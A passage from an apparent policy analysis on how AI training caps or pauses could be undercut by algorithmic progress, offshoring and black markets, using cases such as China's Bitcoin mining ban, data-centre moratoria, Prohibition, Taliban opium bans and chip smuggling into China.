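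The estimate of substitution is based on the hashrate, the number of guesses that all miners of a currency make per second, so it doesn't depend on the electricity data. Just before the switch, Ethereum's hashrate was about 830 trillion. Just afterwards, the hashrates of five other currencies rose by 245 trillion in total, so George and colleagues conclude that miners cancelled about 30% of the saving almost immediately. They call this a rough approximation, because a guess takes more work in some currencies than in others, and probably a lower bound, because some chips were put to other uses later. But 60 trillion of the increase was in Litecoin and Dogecoin, whose miners mostly use specialised chips that can't mine Ethereum. Without those two currencies, the estimate falls to 22%.

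Bitcoin's hashrate did not change, because graphics chips cannot mine it profitably. Miners' options depended on how flexible their equipment was. Bitcoin miners banned by China a year earlier had to move their machines abroad, but Ethereum miners could leave theirs plugged in and change the software. AI companies also mostly use flexible chips, which George and colleagues expect to have an even wider range of uses.

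### Better algorithms in place of more compute

During a training pause, developers would still have their staff and chips, and would still want better models. The hardest substitute for a compute cap to restrict is a better algorithm, meaning here any improvement in network design, data or training procedure that gets more capability from the same amount of computation.

To measure this, researchers need a scale that works for both weak and strong models. A single test is not enough, because early models score nearly zero on it and later ones nearly 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assumes that each model has a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, passing 50% where the two are equal. It then finds the values of C and D that best fit all the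 scores. By comparing capability with training compute over time, the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. That is less than a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, an older and weaker model.

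Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. After t years, a run at the cap produces a model as capable as one that would have taken 10²⁴ × 6ᵗ FLOP with the methods available when the cap began. The equivalent compute reaches 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and 10²⁶, roughly the level of the 2026 frontier, after about two years and seven months, without anyone breaking the rule. The parties to a treaty with a FLOP threshold would have to keep lowering it to hold capabilities constant.

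The cap would still make a difference. Without it, developers would have larger runs as well as better algorithms, which would put them at least a hundred times ahead of where the cap keeps them. Over a short halt, better algorithms have a modest effect, since six months of progress at this rate multiplies the value of a given run by about 2.4.

### How much algorithmic progress needs compute

The sixfold rate comes from years when developers were hiring quickly and buying more and more chips. They find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so progress would slow if a halt also restricted them.

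| Speed of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | A 10²⁴ run after two years is worth | Time until it is worth 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| Half | 2.4 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 years |
| A quarter | 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 10.3 years |

The middle row may be close to the truth even without a slowdown. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run at the cap after two years would perform as well as an 8 × 10²⁴ run at the start.

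How far a halt would slow research depends on what it restricts. A cap on the size of single runs still allows smaller experiments, and might even increase their number. A developer barred from doing one run of 10²⁶ FLOP could use the same chips for a hundred runs of 10²⁴. A cap on a company's total research compute would limit the smaller experiments too. If the speed of research is proportional to experiment compute to the power 0.4, ten times the compute makes research 2.5 times as fast. Halving the speed would then take a nearly sixfold cut in experiment compute, and reducing it to a quarter would take a 32-fold cut. The 0.4 is only a guess, and if the true exponent is higher, smaller cuts would be enough.

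Nobody has established that number. Companies act as if experiments matter, since final runs take only a minority of their spending on research compute, but that doesn't show how well researchers would manage with less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading developers. In one version of their analysis, researchers could readily make up for a shortage of compute with more work. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra work hardly helped. They could not tell from the data which version is right. A cap on the size of runs would stop the largest models from growing, so experiments would not have to grow either. That makes the first version more plausible under a cap than it is today.

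Another result suggests that a low cap on the size of training runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that could substitute for larger runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested some of the improvements that had supposedly made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments, combined with published results on methods they did not test, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows with the size of the run. If newer inventions also help more in larger runs, algorithms would improve more slowly for developers limited to small ones.

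The help that researchers get from AI works against this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems automating more and more of the work of building their successors. During a training pause, those systems could keep writing code and proposing ideas, although someone would still have to test the ideas on chips.

### Further training, longer thinking and copying

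Developers can also get more out of existing models. One way is to train them further, especially by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. A cap on training compute prevents this only if it counts the FLOP of the original run, which would put a frontier model over the limit already. If only new FLOP count, the developer can keep adding training in instalments.

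A second way is to use more computation each time someone runs the model, by letting it reason for longer or having many copies attempt a problem and picking the best answer. OpenAI's o1 combined longer reasoning with extra reinforcement learning. It scores 2.28 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 1.77 for GPT-4o, which came out earlier the same year. The best models gain about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the difference equals about eleven months of ordinary progress. o1 also scores higher than GPT-4.5, which scores 2.09 and was OpenAI's largest model when the company released it in 2025. These scores don't show how much of o1's gain came from the extra training and how much from the longer reasoning.

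Developers have to pay for computation at the time of use with every question, whereas they pay for a training run only once. But they could switch chips freed by a pause to this work the next day, much as Ethereum's miners switched to other currencies overnight.

The third way, called distillation, is to train a small model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its much larger model R1. The small model then solved 73% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. When DeepSeek trained the same small model with reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47%. A distilled model seldom surpasses the model it learned from, so during a pause distillation would mainly help other companies catch up with the leaders. Distillation also complicates the sixfold estimate,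 because some small models have improved only because their developers could learn from large ones, and a long cap would prevent new large ones from being built.

It is hard to say in general whether these substitutes are more or less dangerous than the training runs they replace. Longer reasoning uses a model that evaluators already know, though it may bring out abilities they have not tested. Better algorithms are more worrying in one respect, because they remain after the halt ends and make a given capability affordable to people who could never have paid for a frontier run.

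A limit could also apply to something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Better pre-training algorithms lower the loss even when they use little compute, so a loss limit would restrict progress that a compute cap allows. But as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to keep improving a model without exceeding the limit.

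## Offshoring: when the activity moves abroad

Unlike Ethereum's miners, China's Bitcoin miners had specialised machines with almost no other use, so when their government banned mining in 2021 they had to switch them off, hide them or send them abroad. As a formula, the leakage rate L is:

L = (rise elsewhere caused by the ban) ÷ (fall at home caused by the ban)

Researchers have to estimate both numbers by comparison with what would have happened without the ban.

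Leakage matters only if the harm crosses borders. A town that bans a noisy factory becomes quieter even if the factory reopens elsewhere and L is 100%. Carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, and so might a dangerous AI model. China's stated reasons for its ban included a global goal, cutting carbon emissions, and a domestic one, freeing electricity for other users.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

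China's lead in Bitcoin mining was shrinking well before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Rauchs's team at the University of Cambridge got the data from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and split the income. The pools covered about 37% of the network, and the team estimated miners' locations from the internet addresses they used to connect.

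On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. By 18 June the four provinces with about 90% of the country's mining had ordered miners to stop. Many of these miners already moved their machines every year from Xinjiang, where power comes mainly from coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there is cheap.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) continues the series after the ban:

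| Share of world hashrate | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.11% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.40% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.10% | 13.22% |

The world total fell to 57 EH/s (quintillions of guesses per second) on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, nearly its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

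A simple before-and-after comparison of these figures gives an absurd leakage rate of about 230%, because it includes growth that the ban didn't cause. Mining in other countries was already growing fast before the ban, and Bitcoin's record price in November 2021 would have attracted new machines anyway. The American numbers imply a world total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021 and 188 a year later. If the total in April 2021 was about the same as in January, China's hashrate fell from roughly 69 EH/s to 40 while everyone else's rose from 80 to 148. The leakage rate is the rise divided by the fall.

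### How much moved to the United States

George and colleagues tried to remove that growth with the difference-in-differences method, comparing monthly electricity use in the four mining provinces with use in the rest of China from 2018 to July 2023. They allowed for weather, season and each province's trend. After the ban, use fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, or about 5%. Together, the four declines equal 0.59% of China's electricity consumption. The two groups of provinces had moved in parallel before the ban, and the result held up when the researchers allowed for Covid lockdowns and the energy targets Beijing was enforcing at the time.

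The economists then used customs records to trace the machines. Chinese exports of mining equipment to countries with a mining industry rose by 30% relative to similar products such as scanners and keyboards, and the United States accounted for the increase. Within the United States, the machines went mostly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Electricity use in each of the five main mining states rose by 416 GWh a month because businesses and factories used more, while household use stayed flat. Old coal plants in those states ran for 1.8 more hours a day. The match between where the machines went, where electricity use rose and when both happened is unusually good evidence that an activity relocated.

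To calculate the leakage rate, George and colleagues put both countries into one model. It gave a fall of 1,692 GWh a month in each of the four Chinese provinces and a rise of 419 in each of the five American states:

L = (5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) = 2,095 ÷ 6,768 ≈ 31%

The rate was 37% for electricity from fossil fuels. By these estimates, 31 to 37 of every 100 units that China cut reappeared in the United States, and the other 63 to 69 stayed cut.

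The true leakage rate may be higher. The separate analyses of the two countries found a fall of 4,679 GWh in China and a rise of 2,078 GWh in the United States, a leakage rate of 44%, or 54% for fossil fuels. The combined model has one term for the change in mining regions in both countries and another for how far China's mining regions departed from it. China's actual fall is the sum of the two. If 1,692 GWh is only the departure, the fall is 1,692 − 419 = 1,273 GWh, close to the separate estimate, and the leakage rate is 41%, or 54% for fossil fuels after the same correction. In that case, only 46 to 59 of every 100 units cut in China were a net reduction.

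### Why the world total recovered so quickly

Even 54% looks low for a network that recovered within months. One reason is that the calculation covers only China and the United States, so it leaves out Kazakhstan, whose share of world mining more than doubled between April and August 2021. George and colleagues looked for an effect in other mining countries and found no significant change, but their test averaged countries moving in opposite directions, such as Kazakhstan, which grew, and Iran, whose reported hashrate almost disappeared.

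Hashrate also recovers faster than electricity use, because newer machines make more guesses with the same power. Even if hashrate returns to its old level, the ban may have had a lasting effect, since the network would probably have grown well past that level without the ban.

Still, there is a reason to expect leakage from a Bitcoin ban to keep rising. The network issues the same number of new coins however many machines are running, so when miners drop out, the software makes the puzzle easier and the remaining miners earn more. China's ban therefore raised the income of miners elsewhere until enough new machines arrived to compete for it. George and colleagues find that the effects in the United States grew over time. Their leakage rate is an average over about two years and two countries, so it is best read as a minimum.

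### Mining that never left China

China's reported hashrate was zero in July and August 2021 but jumped to 30 EH/s in September, 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. Many miners had probably never stopped. They would have connected through foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be abroad, and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. The same data put 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the Centre knows of no significant mines in either country.

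George and colleagues defend the location data by arguing that a detour through a distant server slows a miner's connection and costs money. That would discourage hiding in normal times, but a miner who would otherwise lose everything would gladly pay. The global hashrate is better evidence that the ban had a real effect, because it doesn't depend on where miners appear to be. It fell by about as much as China had been contributing, so most Chinese machines must have stopped for a while. By August it had recovered to about 120 EH/s, and nobody can tell how much of this came from hidden Chinese sites. A miner in China with an American proxy counts as American, so some of the apparent move abroad was concealment.

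Electricity use fell in three of the four mining provinces but not in Sichuan. George and colleagues suggest that miners there could draw hidden power from small dams, and that the provincial government was slow to enforce the ban.

Mining in China has continued ever since. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) put China's share of global computing power at 14.05% in late 2025, or about 145 EH/s. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives 12.2% and 115 EH/s for the third quarter of 2026, which makes China the third-largest mining country, after the United States and Russia. Both estimates exceed China's computing power before the ban, though today's machines use far less electricity per guess. Proxies can distort these estimates too, but sales figures also suggest that mining has recovered. The mining-machine maker Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3%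 in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Much of the revival is in Xinjiang, which has cheap electricity that it cannot send to other provinces.

Kazakhstan did not keep its gains. Power cuts forced miners to suspend work in the winter of 2021–22, and the government raised their taxes and cracked down on unregistered mines. By 2026, the country had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

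### Halts on building data centres

When a government stops new data centres, a company picks a site abroad for the building it hasn't started yet. It doesn't have to ship any equipment, so no customs record shows the change.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using about 7% of its electricity. It began to allow a few efficient ones again in 2022. Across the strait, the Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 and several hundred in 2024. Many people in the industry regard this boom as overflow from Singapore, and some of it surely was, because Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no delay. But most of the growth came after Singapore had ended its moratorium, during a worldwide rush to build for AI. Johor also had cheap land and power, which Singapore would have lacked under any policy. Calculating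 a leakage rate would require an estimate of how many megawatts Singapore would have approved without the halt. It approved only about 80 in the first round afterwards, but it was still rationing capacity.

Local governments in the United States have adopted more than 300 data center bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). States have been more cautious. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide measure (WXXI News, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

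In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would stop the state's environmental department from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*). Governor Kathy Hochul left the bill unsigned and on 14 July issued her own executive order, the first statewide halt in the country. The order applies from 50 megawatts and exempts hospitals, research centres and universities (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Hochul has spoken of about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state completes an environmental study (Foley & Lardner, 2026, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*). In early December the bill was still on its way to the governor, and residents and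 environmental groups were urging her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Construction unions had opposed the bill because they expected it to drive data centres to other states for good. It is too early to test this. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that projects asking for nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May 2026. If developers withdraw those requests, the total withdrawn would overstate New York's loss, because developers often apply in several places for a project they will build only once. A fair test would compare new plans in neighbouring states with plans in similar states further away, before and after the order.

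Local halts have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. There has therefore been little activity to displace. This could change. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that by the day after the November elections, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026 and favoured tighter controls in 46. About 40% of planned American capacity is in states that want a pause, according to Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*.

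As long as other sites are available, refusing a permit in New York doesn't reduce the number of AI chips that factories make. Buyers will install the chips elsewhere, so the leakage rate for computing power is probably close to 100%. New Yorkers can still get what they wanted, because their concerns were electricity bills, water and noise. But people who support the moratorium to slow AI get almost nothing from it until most of the other sites are closed too.

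### What would let AI training move

If one country paused training, its developers might move their runs abroad, or foreign developers might train more than they had planned. Both would be leakage. A foreign developer that carries on as planned adds nothing to the leakage rate, although it does catch up. People who object that China would continue during an American pause are often worried about losing the American lead, which could shrink even if the leakage rate were zero.

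A half-trained model is easy to move. Suppose it has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. With a common training method, saving the model so that training can resume takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes in all. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that abroad in a little over three hours. The training data takes longer, but the developer can copy it in advance.

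The chips are much harder to move. Bitcoin miners often keep their machines in shipping containers and need little besides electricity. George and colleagues expect AI data centres to be less mobile because they depend on advanced cooling and fast fibre connections. A gigawatt site takes years to plan and build, and American chips need an export licence for many destinations. Old mining sites could shorten the wait because they already have land and a grid connection. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. Even so, a developer could hardly move a frontier training site during a six-month pause.

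Renting chips that are already abroad is faster. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data, to build AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The company did not have to smuggle the chips into China. Rented capacity is less useful for the largest runs. If a developer can find only a fifth as many chips abroad as it has at home, a three-month run takes fifteen months, and runs much longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense. A short pause would therefore push mainly smaller runs abroad, unless developers had secured large foreign sites beforehand.

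Staff could move more easily than chips. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*. Many of them could work in a second country, but they would need an employer there with enough chips. Most would also have little reason to emigrate if their company kept paying them through a short halt.

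The strongest restraint on moving abroad is probably the law. China closed mines on its own territory, and miners could ship their machines abroad and start again. The United States could forbid its companies to train models above a limit anywhere in the world, including through subsidiaries and on rented servers. The companies' headquarters, bank accounts and most of their managers are within its reach. The export controls imposed on Anthropic show how far an order to one company can extend. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality in time, so in June 2026 it withdrew both models for everyone.

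An order of this kind does not bind foreign companies. The day after Anthropic's withdrawal, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. The advertising may well have been a response to the controls, but training a model takes longer than a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, treat the release itself as a response. They also note that Chinese models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That rise began well before the June 2026 controls order, so the order cannot explain it.

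The concern about offshoring is more plausible for a long pause than a short one. In the first months, customers would have little reason to leave American developers, since they would still be selling some of the best models. Once foreign models were better, customers would switch, and their money would pay for more training abroad.

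## Black markets and secret programmes

Some of the Bitcoin miners who seemed to leave China in 2021 had stayed and were mining in secret. Economists can predict a good deal about smugglers and bootleggers from prices, because they hide their activities to make money. Prices are of little use for predicting what governments will do, because they hide programmes to gain military or political power.

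### How a ban changes price and revenue

In a competitive market, a legal seller charges roughly what a product costs to supply. An illegal seller has to cover three more costs: hiding the business, losing some of the goods to the police, and being punished. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, combine them in one formula. If c is the legal cost of a unit, A the cost of hiding it, F the penalty per unit caught and θ the odds of being caught, the price is:

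P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Suppose a unit costs $100 to make and $20 to hide, the police catch one unit in five, and the penalty is equivalent to $200. The police catch one unit for every four that get through, so θ is 0.25. The price is 120 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 200 = $200, twice what it would be without the ban.

What happens to sellers' revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. If a ban raises costs, and therefore the price, by a small percentage Δc, the quantity changes by about e × Δc and revenue by about (1 + e) × Δc. For a 10% rise:

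- If e is −0.5, people buy 5% less and revenue rises by about 5%.
- If e is −1.5, people buy 15% less and revenue falls by about 5%.

Demand is inelastic if its price elasticity is between 0 and −1, and Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at about −0.5. When demand is inelastic, stricter enforcement reduces consumption but draws more money and labour into the illegal trade. Sellers who avoid arrest do especially well, because the market price covers penalties they never incur.

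The economists conclude that when demand is inelastic, a government should enforce a ban only if the banned product does more harm than good, counting what its buyers gain from it. Many bans on personal vices may fail that test. People who want to stop the next generation of AI models think a ban would pass it easily, so the argument doesn't refute their case, but it does give them reason to worry that enforcement could make violations more profitable.

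### Alcohol in the United States

National Prohibition began in January 1920 and lasted almost 14 years. Official sales figures stopped, so economists have to infer consumption from the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel use statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years.

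The size of the initial fall in drinking is uncertain, because drinking was already declining. The federal government had restricted alcohol during the First World War, and many states had gone dry before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compares death rates across states from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking. It attributes a reduction of only 10–20% to national Prohibition and almost none to the state bans. Cirrhosis usually takes years of drinking to develop, so these death rates are a poor guide to sudden changes in drinking, but a large and lasting fall in heavy drinking should have shown up in them.

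In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) finds that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Demand may have been inelastic, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or bootleggers may have avoided the law so cheaply that prices hardly rose. He finds some support for the third explanation. The Cato Institute, which opposes Prohibition, cites an older estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that alcohol purchases fell by perhaps 20% between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

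Miron and Zwiebel also found that consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban. If Prohibition had still been holding drinking down, repeal should have caused a jump. But repeal came during the Depression, when people had little to spend, and some states stayed dry. Drinking returned to its pre-Prohibition level over the following decade, which suggests that the ban had changed habits that were slow to change back.

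Without reliable prices, nobody can say whether the ban increased total spending on alcohol. Suppose consumption settled at 65% of its old level because of higher prices alone. If the price elasticity of demand (e) was −0.5, the price must have risen to about 2.4 times its old level, and sellers' revenue must have grown by about 54%. If e was −1.5, the price rose by only a third and revenue fell by 13%.

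### Smuggled soy seed in Brazil

In 1998 Brazil's biosafety commission approved a soybean that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. A consumer group sued, and a federal court blocked commercial planting pending a study of the environmental effects. Argentina had allowed the same soybean since 1996. Farmers in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, which borders Argentina, began planting smuggled seed because it made weeding cheaper.

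The ban hardly raised farmers' costs. Modified seed was sold legally just across a long land border, and once farmers had smuggled it in, they could replant seed from their own harvests. A hectare takes roughly 60 kilograms of soybeans to sow and yields more than two tonnes, so each harvest could supply seed for some forty times the area. By 2003, an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of Brazil's soybean crop was modified, and well over half in Rio Grande do Sul.

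The federal government then had to choose between destroying the harvest of thousands of farmers and letting them break the law. It allowed them to sell the 2003 crop, then to plant the next one, and in 2005 Congress made the legalisation permanent. The court had wanted a study before anyone planted the crop, but farmers planted millions of hectares without one, and officials knew less about where it was growing than they would have if planting had been licensed.

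A trained AI model is more like the seed than like alcohol, because someone who obtains a copy can make as many more as they like. Seizing one copy therefore achieves little. Chips are different because each one has to come from a factory.

### The Taliban's two opium bans

The Taliban have banned opium poppies twice, and both times cultivation collapsed within a year. In July 2000 their leader, Mullah Omar, prohibited planting. UN surveys recorded a fall from about 82,000 hectares that year to 8,000 in 2001, and most of the remaining crop was in territory the Taliban didn't control. The price rose about tenfold. The Taliban had not stopped the trade in existing opium, so anyone who held a stock made large profits. An American-led invasion removed the regime in late 2001, so nobody knows how long the ban would have lasted. By the next harvest, farmers were growing almost as much as before.

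After returning to power, the Taliban announced a second ban on opium poppies in April 2022. They let farmers gather that year's crop, and cultivation fell by 95% in 2023, according to the UN Information Service (2024). It rose slightly to 12,800 hectares in 2024, then fell to 10,200 in 2025. The *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), found that most farmers were still obeying the ban, although drought had also reduced the crop. Few bans have produced such a large measured fall. Poppies grow for months in open fields, where soldiers and satellites can see them.

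Then the ban weakened. Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026) reports the next UNODC survey's figures of 43,000 hectares of poppy in 2026 and 1,500 tonnes of opium, five times as much opium as the year before. Better rain also increased the harvest. Taliban spokesman Qani rejected the findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

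High prices help to explain the return. Free Malaysia Today's *UN survey finds Afghanistan’s opium farming falls 20% in 2025* (2025) reported an opium price of $570 a kilogram in 2025, 27% less than in 2024. Afghan Paper's Persian-language report on the 2026 survey, *تولید تریاک در افغانستان پنج برابر بیشتر شده است* (2026), gives a price of about $500, compared with less than $100 before the ban.

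| Harvest | Area (hectares) | Opium (tonnes) | Price per kg | Value of harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, at pre-ban prices | 232,000 | 6,200 | under $100 | under $620 million |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 300 | $570 | about $170 million |
| 2026 | 43,000 | 1,500 | about $500 | $525 million |

The value for 2026 is lower than output times price because three-quarters of the poppy area was in the north-east, where opium is cheaper. The value for 2022 is hypothetical, since the announcement pushed prices up during the harvest and farmers earned much more.

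Going by these values, growers' revenue fell by around 70% between 2022 and 2025, as it would if demand were elastic. Heroin users' demand is inelastic, but traders could supply them from old stocks. KabulNow (2026) cites UNODC's estimate that the stocks could last until the end of 2026 if consumption stayed at its pre-ban level. The ban therefore took income from farmers and gave traders a large profit on their existing stocks, while the stocks partly shielded heroin users from its effects. As the stocks run out, buyers will depend on new opium, and each field will become more valuable to its owner.

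Farmers also had little else to live on. UNODC blamed deepening poverty for the return of secret poppy growing, according to the Associated Press' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation despite Taliban ban* (2026). Farmers interviewed for Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026) spoke of debt, failed crops and a lack of alternatives. Cultivation in 2026 was still 81% below its 2022 level. A government willing to use force suppressed a profitable crop for three harvests, but it did not remove farmers' reasons for growing it.

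### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation of an arms treaty, and market demand does not explain it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and signed it, then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly inside a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Former insiders put the workforce in the tens of thousands.

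The treaty provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States accused them of violating the treaty but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, twenty years after the treaty was signed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

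Higher prices drive some buyers out of a black market, but the Soviet government paid for its programme from the state budget. The treaty may even have made the weapons more attractive to the Soviet Union by ensuring that its rivals had none. Some people in the programme also thought they were only keeping up with those rivals. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, recalled that he had believed the Americans were hiding their own programme. Because neither country could inspect the other, the United States could not prove him wrong.

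The Soviet case shows that a state can hide an enterprise with tens of thousands of employees for well over a decade, even when other governments suspect it. The world would not necessarily have been safer without the treaty, since the Soviet programme was older than the treaty and most other countries seem to have complied.

### How many AI chips reach China illegally

The closest thing to a black market in AI is the smuggling of advanced chips into China, which the United States has restricted from buying them since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's, roughly as much as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute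 Does China Have?* gives a higher Chinese total of about 2.7 million H100s, which includes Western chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that total.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent because some cases were used in both.

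The result depends heavily on an assumed detection rate and on two cases. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chips. In one of them, Nvidia could not at first locate about 50,000 chips that it had sold to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

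Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on known cases. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but those reasons rarely produce a gap this large.

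Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls have made them more expensive but not unobtainable. The premium is much smaller than the one on Afghan opium. One reason is that selling the chips in China doesn't break Chinese law, so most of the legal risk falls on people outside the country. Another is that Chinese companies can instead buy Chinese chips or legally rent American ones in South-East Asia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Because of these alternatives, demand for smuggled chips is probably quite elastic, and stricter enforcement would reduce smugglers' revenue, although much of the money would go to owners of rented chips instead.

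### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

American prosecutors have brought increasingly large cases. The Justice Department announced in December 2025, in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and the government had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

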